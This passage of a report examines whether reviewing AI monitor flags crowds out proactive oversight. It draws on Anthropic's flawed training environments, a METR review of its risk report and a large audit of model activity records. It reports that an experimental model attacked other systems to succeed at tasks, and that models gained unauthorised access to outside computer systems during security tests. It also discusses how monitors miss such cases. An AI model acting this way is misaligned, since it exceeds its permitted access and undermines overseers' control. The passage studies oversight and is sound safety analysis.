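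The neglected flags may have caused later problems. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 environments with known flaws, and in simulations the model attacked other systems to succeed at its tasks. The company also suspects that leftover flaws contributed to real incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. If dismissed flags make later models behave worse, those models will generate more flags, completing the feedback loop. But the experiment concentrated the flaws far more than ordinary training would, so it doesn't show how strong the loop is in practice.

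This episode does not show that reviewing flags reduced proactive oversight. Anthropic dealt with the backlog by stopping the flow of new environments, an option that police departments lack when they respond to acoustic sensors. In the same months it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. That work mainly strengthened its defences, but it shows that a laboratory can draw on staff outside its oversight teams. At least some of the displaced work was therefore product development.

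The company also acknowledged that its spring effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it generally had software review only a sample of the records afterwards. The unauthorised access happened in evaluations of this kind. Reviewers may have been too busy with other flags to notice this gap, but the company did not give that as the reason, and it could equally have misjudged where the danger was.

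### METR's judgement of the monitoring

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside researchers at METR, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Misaligned models are those that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

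Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

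They did not examine how reviewers spent their time, so their doubts are not evidence that alerts displace proactive work. The doubts do affect which work is most useful. If monitors miss serious problems, spending more time on flags will not reveal them, but red-teaming and random reading might. And if the risk is low because models' abilities are limited, red-teaming and random reading will become more important as models improve.

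### Overload among human overseers

Security staff also increasingly oversee AI by checking the reasoning of software that investigates alerts for them. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes how this might work on a submarine. A sailor who runs the combat control system also watches a security display covering nearly a thousand connected devices. Some of its alerts never clear, because they result from how the system was installed. Conklin and colleagues argue that an overloaded sailor will either ignore the display or approve whatever the software concludes.

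One proposal is to estimate how busy the sailor is from data that the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it manoeuvres. When the sailor is busy, the software would handle more alerts by itself and show only the riskiest steps of its reasoning. It would show more when connections to the outside make an attack more likely. To preserve some proactive oversight, the software would record every alert it handled alone, for later audit, and regularly require the sailor to review a sample.

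The design takes into account that a fixed stream of alerts can be manageable in one hour and far too much in the next. But Conklin and colleagues present their main claim, that such data can predict how well people review, as an untested hypothesis. They make an argument about overload but do not measure the work that alerts displace.

### What other settings suggest, and why AI may differ

No study appears to have measured whether reviewing flags or approval requests displaces proactive oversight of AI, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of work. Approval requests, like Chicago's gunshot alerts, need an immediate answer, but a developer can click in seconds while an officer has to drive to the scene. Monitor flags are more like alerts in a security centre, where staff leave some unread when there are too many. Flawed training environments are more like DuPont's worn pumps,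 because putting off repairs can create more work later.

These comparisons may understate the problem, because the number of flags can grow with computing power. A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many agents, but it can't train twice as many reviewers that quickly. If people had to answer every flag, review would soon take up all the time they have for proactive work. Capping the number of reviews would protect that time, but people would see a shrinking share of what agents do.

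The comparisons may also overstate the problem, because machines can do proactive checks. After the unauthorised access incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken people more than 400 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

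People found the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, after an earlier machine search of about 141,000 records had missed the set that contained it. Staff came across that set in August while gathering records to share with METR. Machines can therefore do most of the reading, but people still have to question whether the search covered the right records, and they need time away from alerts to do it.
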